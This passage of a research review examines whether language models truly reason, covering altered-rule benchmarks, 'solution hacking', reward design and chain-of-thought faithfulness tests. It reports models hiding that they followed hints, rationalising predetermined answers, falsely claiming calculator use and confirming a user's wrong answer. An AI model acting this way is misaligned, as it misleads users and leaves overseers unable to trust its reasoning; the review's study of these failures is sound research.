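|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.01% | 38.14% | 29.87 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.92% | 58.69% | 11.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.24% | 43.64% | 35.60 |
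| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.06% | 73.35% | 7.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.44% | 22.03% | 24.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.80% | 36.78% | 11.02 |

Models trained on outcomes often restated the new rule in their chain of thought and then used the normal order of operations. Chen and colleagues explain this by pointing out that, on ordinary problems, the remembered rule already gives the right answer. A reward for right answers therefore gives the model no reason to learn to check which rule the prompt states. They express the consequence as a bound on the model's expected loss on new kinds of problem:

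loss ≥ (1 − η) · δ

Here η is the share of problem types on which the shortcut works, and δ is the smallest average loss on the others. If the shortcut works on 80% of problem types and δ is 0.5, the loss is at least 0.1. Collecting more problems of the same types leaves η unchanged, so it doesn't lower the bound. But the bound assumes that the model relies on the shortcut, so it can't show that real models do.

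The altered problems may be harder than the originals, which would explain some of the gap. Added difficulty would not explain why the gap was so much smaller under process supervision, because both versions of each model were tested on the same problems and had similar accuracy under the usual rules. But the models are small, and the paper gives little detail about the training, so the process-supervised models may have had more training in following unusual instructions.

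### Facts that conflict with the real world

A prompt can also change a fact about the world. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open questions about imaginary changes in science, technology, history and society. A typical question would be what might have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted.

Such questions have no single right answer, so a judge model, GPT-5.4, grades the explanation in two ways. It breaks the response into claims and measures the share of causal links between them that the text supports. It also rates the response against criteria written for that question, such as whether the response stays within the imagined premise. The final score is the average of the two. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The lowest score was 51.99.

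The failure most like a shortcut is drifting from the premise, for example by assuming that real-world rules still apply. This occurred in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's responses that scored below 60 and 38.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gaps in the causal explanation were more common for every model, occurring in 49.3% to 70.3% of these low-scoring responses.

Several checks support the scoring. Asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter responses changed its score by less than a point, and responses that only restated the question averaged 6.04. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge gave the same ranking. However, WhatIfBench has no matching questions about the real world, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the changed facts. It also grades the written explanation, which may not reflect how the model reached its conclusions.

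### When a fall has another cause

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple made several puzzles larger without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size, even when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. The researchers interpreted this as a limit on the models' reasoning.

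Critics argued that output limits could explain the collapse. A tower of N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimated about ten tokens per move. Writing the solution once would then take about 10,000 tokens, but repeating the whole list of moves so far at every step would take about 5.2 million (5 × 1,023²). The objection therefore depends heavily on how much the model has to write.

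*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens to solve the Tower of Hanoi, to test whether output limits explained their failures. None of the models ran out, so output limits were probably not the main cause.

A second, stronger objection concerns the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who can be left together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the versions tested were mathematically unsolvable, so failing to solve them is not evidence of bad reasoning. The Apple researchers later limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They also tested Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle that needs fewer moves, and again found that supplying the algorithm didn't help much. The results still show that these models struggled to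 carry out long procedures, but not that they relied on familiar wording or remembered answers.

A long procedure may itself lead a model to take shortcuts. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models grammars and asked whether each one could produce a particular string of symbols. Larger grammars and longer strings require more steps, but reasoning models including o3 eventually started using fewer tokens as the problems got harder. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, they saw models switch from working through the rules to guessing. The grammars were newly generated, so memory of a familiar version can't explain this.

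### When a question generator has its own patterns

A model can learn the patterns in how a program writes questions, even though generating new questions by program seems a good way to prevent memorisation. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found this problem in CLADDER, a widely used generator of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect.

A CLADDER question describes which variables affect one another, usually gives some probabilities, and then asks something like whether a treatment raises the chance of recovery. Answering properly can require adjusting for other variables. But in questions about average effects, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease almost always gave the right answer.

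Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on features of CLADDER questions such as their length and whether the first probability was larger than the second. It answered 87% of the questions correctly, although it could not reason about causes. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7%. The questions have been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned the same patterns in training.

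They then removed the background conditions and the description of which variables affect which. This lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing the probabilities, either alone or along with this other information, should have left the models guessing, but they still scored 11 to 21 points above 50%. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

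This is good evidence that a high CLADDER score doesn't establish causal reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the models never reason about causes, since a model may calculate when it has the numbers and fall back on common sense when it doesn't. Some questions can also be answered without numbers, because the generator gives the same answer to every question of the same type and wording.

Clarke and colleagues also tested whether the models' skill carried over to CounterBench, another causal benchmark. They found that every frontier model, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning, scored about 50%, while their own random forest scored 79.1%. But Wang and colleagues report 83.57% for GPT-5.5. The prompt may explain some of the gap between the two GPT-5.5 scores, because Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers. Until someone resolves the difference, the 50% score is poor evidence of what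 GPT-5.5 can do.

### Controls that separate the explanations

The right control depends on which alternative explanation a researcher wants to rule out.

| Possible cause of a lower score | Useful control |
|---|---|
| The new version is harder | Have people solve both versions, and match the number and difficulty of the steps |
| The text is longer or awkward | Add a version with the same length and style but the familiar content |
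| The output limit is too low | Count the answers that were cut off, then raise the limit |
| The problem is ambiguous or impossible | Use a program to check that it has exactly one solution |
| The questions contain simple patterns | Train a simple classifier on them and report its score |

Removing evidence instead tests whether a model can get the answer without it. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deletes single examples from linguistics puzzles and records which questions depend on each one. If a model keeps answering correctly without an example that the solution needs, it must be guessing or using outside knowledge. Comparing questions that need the example with those that don't helps separate the effect of losing needed evidence from the general effect of a shorter prompt.

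*SynthWorlds* (Gu et al., 2026) used parallel worlds to test questions about facts, so that the reasoning could stay the same while the usefulness of memorised knowledge changed. Models did worse when they could not rely on that knowledge. Helping them find and combine the facts they needed reduced this gap but did not remove it.

### How newer models compare

Newer models and reasoning models generally lose less accuracy. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) disguised several kinds of logic problem and found average drops of 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for the reasoning model o4-mini. In the addition test, o1 lost 6 points between the least and most misleading symbols, while GPT-4o lost 54. But R1, which is also a reasoning model, lost 56, so reasoning does not reliably prevent these losses.

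Progress on the original problems is less informative. Accuracy on CLADDER rose from 55.5% for GPT-3.5 to 94.7% for GPT-5.5, but patterns in its questions, rather than better reasoning, may account for part of the gain. The largest drops came from older or small models. Beyer and Reed tested nothing newer than R1 on the disguised Einstein and Zebra puzzles, and Chen and colleagues tested altered rules only on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

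## Does a correct answer show that the model reasoned?

Perturbation tests look for shortcuts by changing the question. Another approach keeps the question the same and examines how the model reached its answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics, physics and chemistry problems in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They found that models often get the right answer without doing the derivation the problem was written to test, and they call this behavior solution hacking.

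Solution hacking is a broader category than the semantic shortcut. It includes using association to recall a likely answer from the wording of a problem, but also methods that don't rely on association, such as trying hundreds of numbers until one fits.

### What counts as solution hacking

A solution is a hack if its final answer is right but a shortcut replaces the reasoning that the problem targets. Ren and colleagues turn this into three criteria:

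- **Targeted crux:** the shortcut replaces a step that the problem is meant to test. Guessing an incidental value doesn't count.
- **Capability bypass:** the method avoids the targeted skill. A valid method that differs from the reference solution doesn't count.
- **Derivational support:** the reasoning shows only that the answer fits some of the conditions, without establishing that it is correct.

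The same technique can therefore be legitimate in one solution and a hack in another. In one chemistry problem, a model derived an equation from the data and tried iron as the unknown metal. This was legitimate because the model also used the equation to rule out the alternatives. In another problem, a model recalled thallium sulfate and checked that it was 81% metal by mass. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so this was a hack.

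Ren and colleagues' main example is less convincing. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes have it as their product. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, looked for primes between 200,130 and 200,200, and multiplied runs of six until one matched. They say this solution meets all three criteria because a numerical search replaced the intended derivation. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so any six primes with the right product must be the answer. The third criterion therefore doesn't seem to apply, and the other two depend on whether the problem's author wanted a different method.

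A clearer example is a physics problem that asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It is designed to test whether the solver can derive the shape from the law of elasticity. The model's derivation stalled, and it gave the memorized answer, a parabola, with a two-line justification.

### How often models do it

Ren and colleagues gave a panel of three judge models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each problem and solution, but not the reference answer. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to contest problems and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult specialist questions.

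Part of this increase comes from the choice of models. Only strong models attempted the textbook problems, while the harder problems were also given to weaker models such as GPT-4.1. With only the strongest current version from each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

These rates also include solutions with wrong answers, which by definition can't be hacks. The share of right answers that the panel flagged is therefore more informative. Across the eleven models that attempted the two harder groups, it ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

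The type of answer may matter as well as the difficulty. PHYBench, a physics benchmark, is among the hardest benchmarks tested, but its rate was only 16%, compared with 42% for the maths questions in Humanity's Last Exam. One possible reason is that whole numbers are easier to guess and check than formulas.

Even in maths, only about 25% of the hacks were searches like the one for the six primes or extrapolations from a few cases. In physics, 66% of hacks involved guessing a formula, and in chemistry 60% involved guessing the answer, usually from memory. Many hacks are therefore fairly close to semantic shortcuts.

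### Adjusting accuracy for shortcuts

Derivation-adjusted accuracy is the share of all problems on which the model gives the right answer and the panel doesn't flag the solution:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of right answers flagged)

For GPT-5.5, this is 48.1% × (1 − 0.210) = 38.0%. For Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it is 46.9% × (1 − 0.110) = 41.7%.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers flagged | Adjusted accuracy |
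|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 leads Kimi-K3 by 1.2 points on accuracy but trails it by 3.7 points on adjusted accuracy. A benchmark meant to measure reasoning could therefore rank the wrong model first if it grades only final answers.

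However, a small number of answers could undo this reversal. The eleven models produced 3,528 solutions, or about 320 each, so GPT-5.5's lead in accuracy is about 4 answers and Kimi-K3's adjusted lead is about 12. Kimi-K3 also failed to respond to 7.2% of the problems.

The voting rule complicates other comparisons. Flagging a solution normally takes two of three votes. No model judges its own solutions, so when a solution comes from one of the three judge models, both other judges must agree to flag it. This stricter requirement may have helped Gemini, which rises from fifth of the eleven models on accuracy to second on adjusted accuracy.

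### How reliable is the panel?

To test the panel, specialists with PhDs labelled 300 solutions without seeing any judge's verdict. The panel agreed with them 75.4% of the time. A judge that never flagged anything would still have agreed with them about 65% of the time, because they considered about 65% of the solutions legitimate. In chemistry, the panel agreed with the specialists 64.9% of the time, slightly less than the 67% that such a judge would have achieved.

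The panel found 63 of the 103 hacks that the specialists identified, or 61%. It also flagged 32 of the 190 solutions that the specialists considered legitimate, so about a third of its flags were wrong.

Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds because the panel's missed hacks outnumbered its false alarms. That may not hold for every model. If the error rates stayed the same, false alarms would outnumber missed hacks in any group where fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks, and most models' right answers may well be such a group. An earlier version with a single judge supports their view, since correcting for the judge's errors raised the estimated rates in all three subjects, but the correction didn't cover right answers separately.

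The labels are uncertain too. Only one specialist labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed. The specialists marked some cases as borderline, and they also found that about 3% of the problems had wrong reference answers or impossible conditions.

Some of the misses suggest that judging a solution can require redoing the work. One model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, and an early version of the judge accepted the claim. The specialist did the arithmetic and found that it was 23² × 1,867. The judges also see only the written solution, so a model could recall an answer, write a convincing derivation for it, and avoid being flagged.

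### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tried telling models not to take shortcuts. Under their strictest instruction, the model had to name its method first, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and abstain if it had guessed any.

On a hard set of maths problems, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, adjusted accuracy fell from 41.2% to 35.2%, and abstention rose from 0% to 27.3%. If the models could have derived the answers they had reached through shortcuts, adjusted accuracy should have risen as they replaced shortcuts with derivations. The fall in adjusted accuracy suggests that they often could not derive those answers.

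The instruction also lowered adjusted accuracy by 6.0 points, so nearly half of the 13.3-point drop in accuracy was in answers that the panel considered legitimate. A milder instruction allowed systematic enumeration where the problem called for it. Across all three subjects, it reduced the share of flagged solutions from 22.3% to 12.6%, while accuracy fell only from 41.5% to 39.8% and adjusted accuracy barely changed, from 34.7% to 35.1%.

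The models could sometimes answer correctly without the shortcut. On maths contest problems, asking them to prove that their answer was the only possible one raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%. But some of the improvement may come from models writing in a style that the panel accepts, because the same specialist labels were used to develop both the instructions and the panel.

All the instructions let the model abstain, because a model that has to answer might hide its shortcuts. This may not help with smaller models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gave models with 8 to 72 billion parameters a similar option, and they almost never used it.

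### What a reward for right answers teaches

Ren and colleagues suspect that training encourages solution hacking, although they didn't test this. Rewarding only final answers favours guessing over abstaining, as right-or-wrong grading does, and gives a correct guess as much credit as a full derivation.

Chen and colleagues, who tested models on maths problems with altered rules, offer a theory of how this could happen. Their bound on a model's loss takes for granted that the model relies on a shortcut. A separate theorem addresses why training might produce such a model, and it makes two main assumptions:

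- **The shortcut is enough in training.** Once you know what the shortcut gives, knowing the result of real reasoning doesn't help you predict the reward.
- **The shortcut is much easier to learn.** A model needs far fewer examples to learn it than to learn the reasoning.

Both assumptions are plausible when every training problem uses the normal order of operations. However, the theorem proves only that a model relying on the shortcut can earn the full reward. The claim that training will favour this model depends on the assumption that training favours whatever is easiest to learn. The first assumption fails if the training data include problems on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so adding such problems is one possible remedy.

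Another remedy is to reward valid steps as well as right answers. Chen and colleagues argue that this rules out shortcuts, as long as a model that uses a shortcut can't also write steps that pass the check. The checker can make some mistakes, but it mustn't miss the same errors the model does.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They analyse a training method that samples many responses to the same question and strengthens those with above-average rewards. On average, the training signal for each kind of response is

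sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

- **p** is the share of responses with sound reasoning.
- **α** and **β** are the chances that sound and unsound reasoning lead to the right answer.
- **σ** is the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 30% of responses use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning does so 20% of the time. The average training signal is then about +1.0 for sound reasoning and −0.43 for unsound reasoning, so training favours sound reasoning even though it checks only the answers.

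This result depends on α being greater than β, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. If a model recalls the right answer 95% of the time but makes an error in 40% of its derivations, the signs reverse and training favours recall. Even when α is greater than β on average, training may discourage most unsound responses, which are poor guesses, while reinforcing one shortcut that reliably gives the right answer.

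The two theories are therefore compatible. Chen and colleagues describe roughly the case where α and β are equal, so the reward favours neither route and the model learns whichever is easier. Which theory applies depends on how well the available shortcuts work on the training problems.

Experiments partly support both views. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training on final answers. On two recent maths competitions, the trained model was more likely to produce at least one solution with both a right answer and sound reasoning, even when each model had up to 1,024 attempts. However, late in training, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly, a substantial share of its right answers to those questions still had flawed reasoning. A small model judged the reasoning, so the exact rates are uncertain.

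In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small model on final answers and another on scores for the whole solution. Sudden jumps to a correct result without a valid derivation fell from 175 to 50 with the second method. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro helped create the scoring system and also judged the results, so its strengths may explain some of the improvement. In *PRIME* (2026), adding a check of the reasoning to the reward raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7%, so checking the reasoning doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

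Training on final answers can also teach a model to do a task without teaching it to use its written steps. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks. On 19 of them, its answers depended less on the written reasoning after training. On tasks where the reasoning had little influence and a second model couldn't recover the answer from it, a version trained to answer directly was about as accurate as the one that wrote out its reasoning.

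### When the derivation is the answer

A model can't complete a proof by guessing a final answer, because it has to produce the derivation. Models used to be poor at this. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an expert review of answers to Olympiad problems, in which only 12.5% of o1's right answers and none of DeepSeek-R1's came with a fully correct solution.

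Models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented an internal model's proof that settled one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. The proof shows that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speeds in a finite time.

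About 10,000 copies of the model, working as agents, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language for proofs, and verifying it. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms, definitions and earlier results, so a plausible jump to the right conclusion isn't enough. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem.

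The proof is strong evidence that AI systems can produce long, valid derivations. Guessing or recalling a known answer can't explain it, because no earlier proof existed. But checking the proof doesn't show how the system found it. According to OpenAI, staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem and later passed the most useful ideas between groups. The agents could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

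The proof also can't settle the dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from unpublished work that he and Levent Alpöge had done with its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before its release, though it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

Other systems openly use trial and error. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), agents draft a proof, run it through Lean, and use the error messages to revise it. Much of this is search, but it isn't solution hacking, because the finished proof establishes the result regardless of how many earlier attempts failed.

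This kind of check works only for claims that someone can state formally and derive from accepted premises. Lean can't check who wrote *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*, or whether a model that answers "Stoppard" identified the play first.

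## Does the written chain of thought show how the answer was reached?

A model that answers "Stoppard" may first write that the play is *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* and that Stoppard wrote it. The model may have followed these steps, which the question requires, or it may have reached "Stoppard" by association and then written steps that lead there. The text could be identical in both cases. Whether it counts as evidence of how the model reached the answer depends on its chain-of-thought faithfulness, which is separate from whether the model reasoned well.

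Researchers mostly use indirect tests to check whether a chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer, because they can't look up what determined the answer. In a hint test, they add a cue to the prompt and, when the model follows it, check whether the chain of thought mentions that. In an intervention test, they edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

### Hint tests

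Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They built sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The feature changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist describes the method in the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*.

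Young used a more recent version in *Lie to Me*, with four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong options at random and ask again with a hint that points to it, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The share that do is the model's faithfulness rate.

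The model gave a different answer without the hint, so the hint presumably caused the change, and a full explanation of the answer would mention it. The inference isn't perfect, because Young asked each question only once without a hint, and a few models may have changed their answers by chance.

The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). When the models followed a hint, their chain of thought acknowledged it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

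Whether models acknowledged a hint depended more on the kind of hint. When they followed a leaked answer key, they acknowledged it in 79.4% of cases, but when they followed a claim that they had previously given the same answer, they acknowledged it in only 35.5%. Reasoning models may be better at this than other models, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention cues significantly more often. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researchers also documented models that followed a hint while writing that they didn't see one.

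Reasoning models usually write their long chain of thought separately from the answer they show the user, and the answer can leave out influences that the reasoning mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two texts in 10,506 cases where models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither text contained such words. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93.0% of its 819 cases, but never in its visible answers.

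These shares are rough because a program counted keywords. Some keywords were ordinary words, such as "source" and "consistent", which could easily appear in a long chain of thought unrelated to the hint.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double Anthropic's 39%. His hints were more explicit and the model may have changed between the studies, but the studies also differed in how they decided what counts as an acknowledgement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases to test how much this choice matters.

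The first method searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and put the rate at 74.4%. The second used the same search, then gave the cases it had missed to a panel of three judge models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third asked one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, and the rate was 69.7%. The highest and lowest rates are 12.9 points apart. (The 74.4% is itself doubtful, because the paper's own breakdown by kind of hint implies about 82%.)

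The table compares the second and third methods.

| Hint | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| A leaked answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

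Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the professor hints, the two methods agreed in 56.5% of cases. They would agree in about 53.7% by chance if one randomly labeled 97.3% of cases "acknowledged" and the other 53.9%. So κ is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

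Most of the disagreement comes from responses in which a model writes that the professor suggested B, then that it analysed the chemistry carefully and also arrived at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems closer to what chain-of-thought faithfulness means. The model had chosen a different option before the professor was mentioned, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably misleading.

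The choice of method can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the search and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. Comparing percentages from studies that used different methods therefore can't show which model's reasoning is more faithful.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, which is a further objection to any hint test. No explanation lists every influence on an answer, and an incomplete one may still be accurate about what it includes. This is a fair point about minor influences, but it is less persuasive when the omitted hint changed the answer, because the remaining text then can't explain why the model switched from the answer it gives without the hint.

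### Intervention tests

Intervention tests don't depend on what the text mentions. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four of them on a model with 175 billion parameters:

- **Early answering:** cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for the answer at that point.
- **Adding mistakes:** put an error into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and ask for the answer.
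- **Paraphrasing:** reword the reasoning, to check whether the exact wording carries hidden information.
- **Filler:** replace the reasoning with rows of dots, to check whether the model benefits just from having more tokens to process.

One question said that 30% of a fictional people own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and correctly chose 7.2%. When Lanham and colleagues changed the 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model continued to 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. The written step had clearly influenced the answer. (Oddly, 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.)

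The reasoning changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. On the science questions, the model would nearly always have given the same answer without the reasoning. The researchers call such reasoning post-hoc, meaning that the model produces it after the conclusion is settled. In further experiments, larger models relied less on their written reasoning for most tasks, plausibly because they could solve more of the problem without it.

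Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy, and the dots didn't help, so the model wasn't using the extra tokens for useful hidden computation. At least the second finding is out of date. In Greenblatt's later test of questions that link unrelated facts, Gemini 3 Pro did better when a list of numbers followed the question.

Both outcomes of an intervention test are hard to interpret. If someone puts an obvious mistake into the reasoning and the model still gives the right answer, then by this test it ignored its reasoning, but most users would want it to ignore the mistake. If the answer changes, that doesn't show that the model needed its reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small models whether statements about history contained anachronisms. Replacing the reasoning with dots rarely changed the answers, so the models could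 answer without it, but replacing it with a misleading argument changed more than half of the answers in every model.

The same model can also do well on a hint test and badly on an intervention test, or the reverse. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful explanations were more likely on questions where the model's initial belief was weak, while answers that stayed the same with and without a chain of thought occurred mostly where it was strong. Neither test alone is therefore a general measure of faithfulness.

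### Rationalising without a hint

Hints and edited reasoning are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions by asking each question in two opposite forms.

When asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the river is further north, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered yes. Instead, it wrote that the two are on different continents, so neither is south of the other in a meaningful sense, and again answered no. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts.

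Each argument looks reasonable by itself, but no single rule supports both. Arcuschin and colleagues think that the model had a tendency to answer no to this kind of question and found an argument to fit. They tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question, and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
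- The model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5% across all questions of that kind.
- The question it did worse on was the one where this lean gave the wrong answer.

GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had 0.04%, or two pairs. Earlier versions of the paper reported rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, which fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are still ambiguous, so a rate of one or two percent is weak evidence against any model.

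Poor recall could also explain many of the unfaithful pairs, but not all of them. In many pairs, the model gave different facts in the two versions, such as two release dates for the same film, and a change of wording could affect which date it retrieved. But among models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the argument changed without any such change in the facts in a median of 18% of those pairs.

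Giving a model more room to reason didn't always make its reasoning more faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of unfaithful reasoning rose slightly when its reasoning limit was raised from 1,024 tokens to 64,000. With the higher limit, it made up reasons for answering yes or no to some questions that it had declined to answer with the lower limit because it lacked information.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for illogical steps in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n above 1, and correctly concluded that only n = 1 works.

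This resembles solution hacking, in which a right answer lacks the derivation the problem calls for. But the researchers also require that the model never acknowledge the gap, and that it call the step illogical when asked about it in a separate chat. They take this as a sign that the stronger models are aware of the error. That inference is fairly weak, because finding a mistake when asked to look for one is easier than avoiding it. The model may actually have jumped from one failed example to the general claim. If so, the text shows the jump accurately, and only the remark about careful examination is misleading. Reasoning models had fewer of these steps than their non-reasoning counterparts in all three pairs the researchers compared.

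### Answers settled before the reasoning

The most direct evidence of rationalisation comes from tracing a model's internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku on a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5 and rounding down. The user said they had got 4 and asked the model to check. The correct answer is 3, but the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and confirmed the 4. The tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the user's 4 to a cosine that would give it. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* also recounts that the model got the problem wrong when the user suggested no answer. In that case, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the tracing suggested that it had guessed.

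Tracing one response takes a lot of work, so other researchers use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something from a model's internal activity. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect when a model follows a hint and rationalises the result. They report that probes can detect this even when it is hard to tell from the text, and even before the model has written any reasoning.

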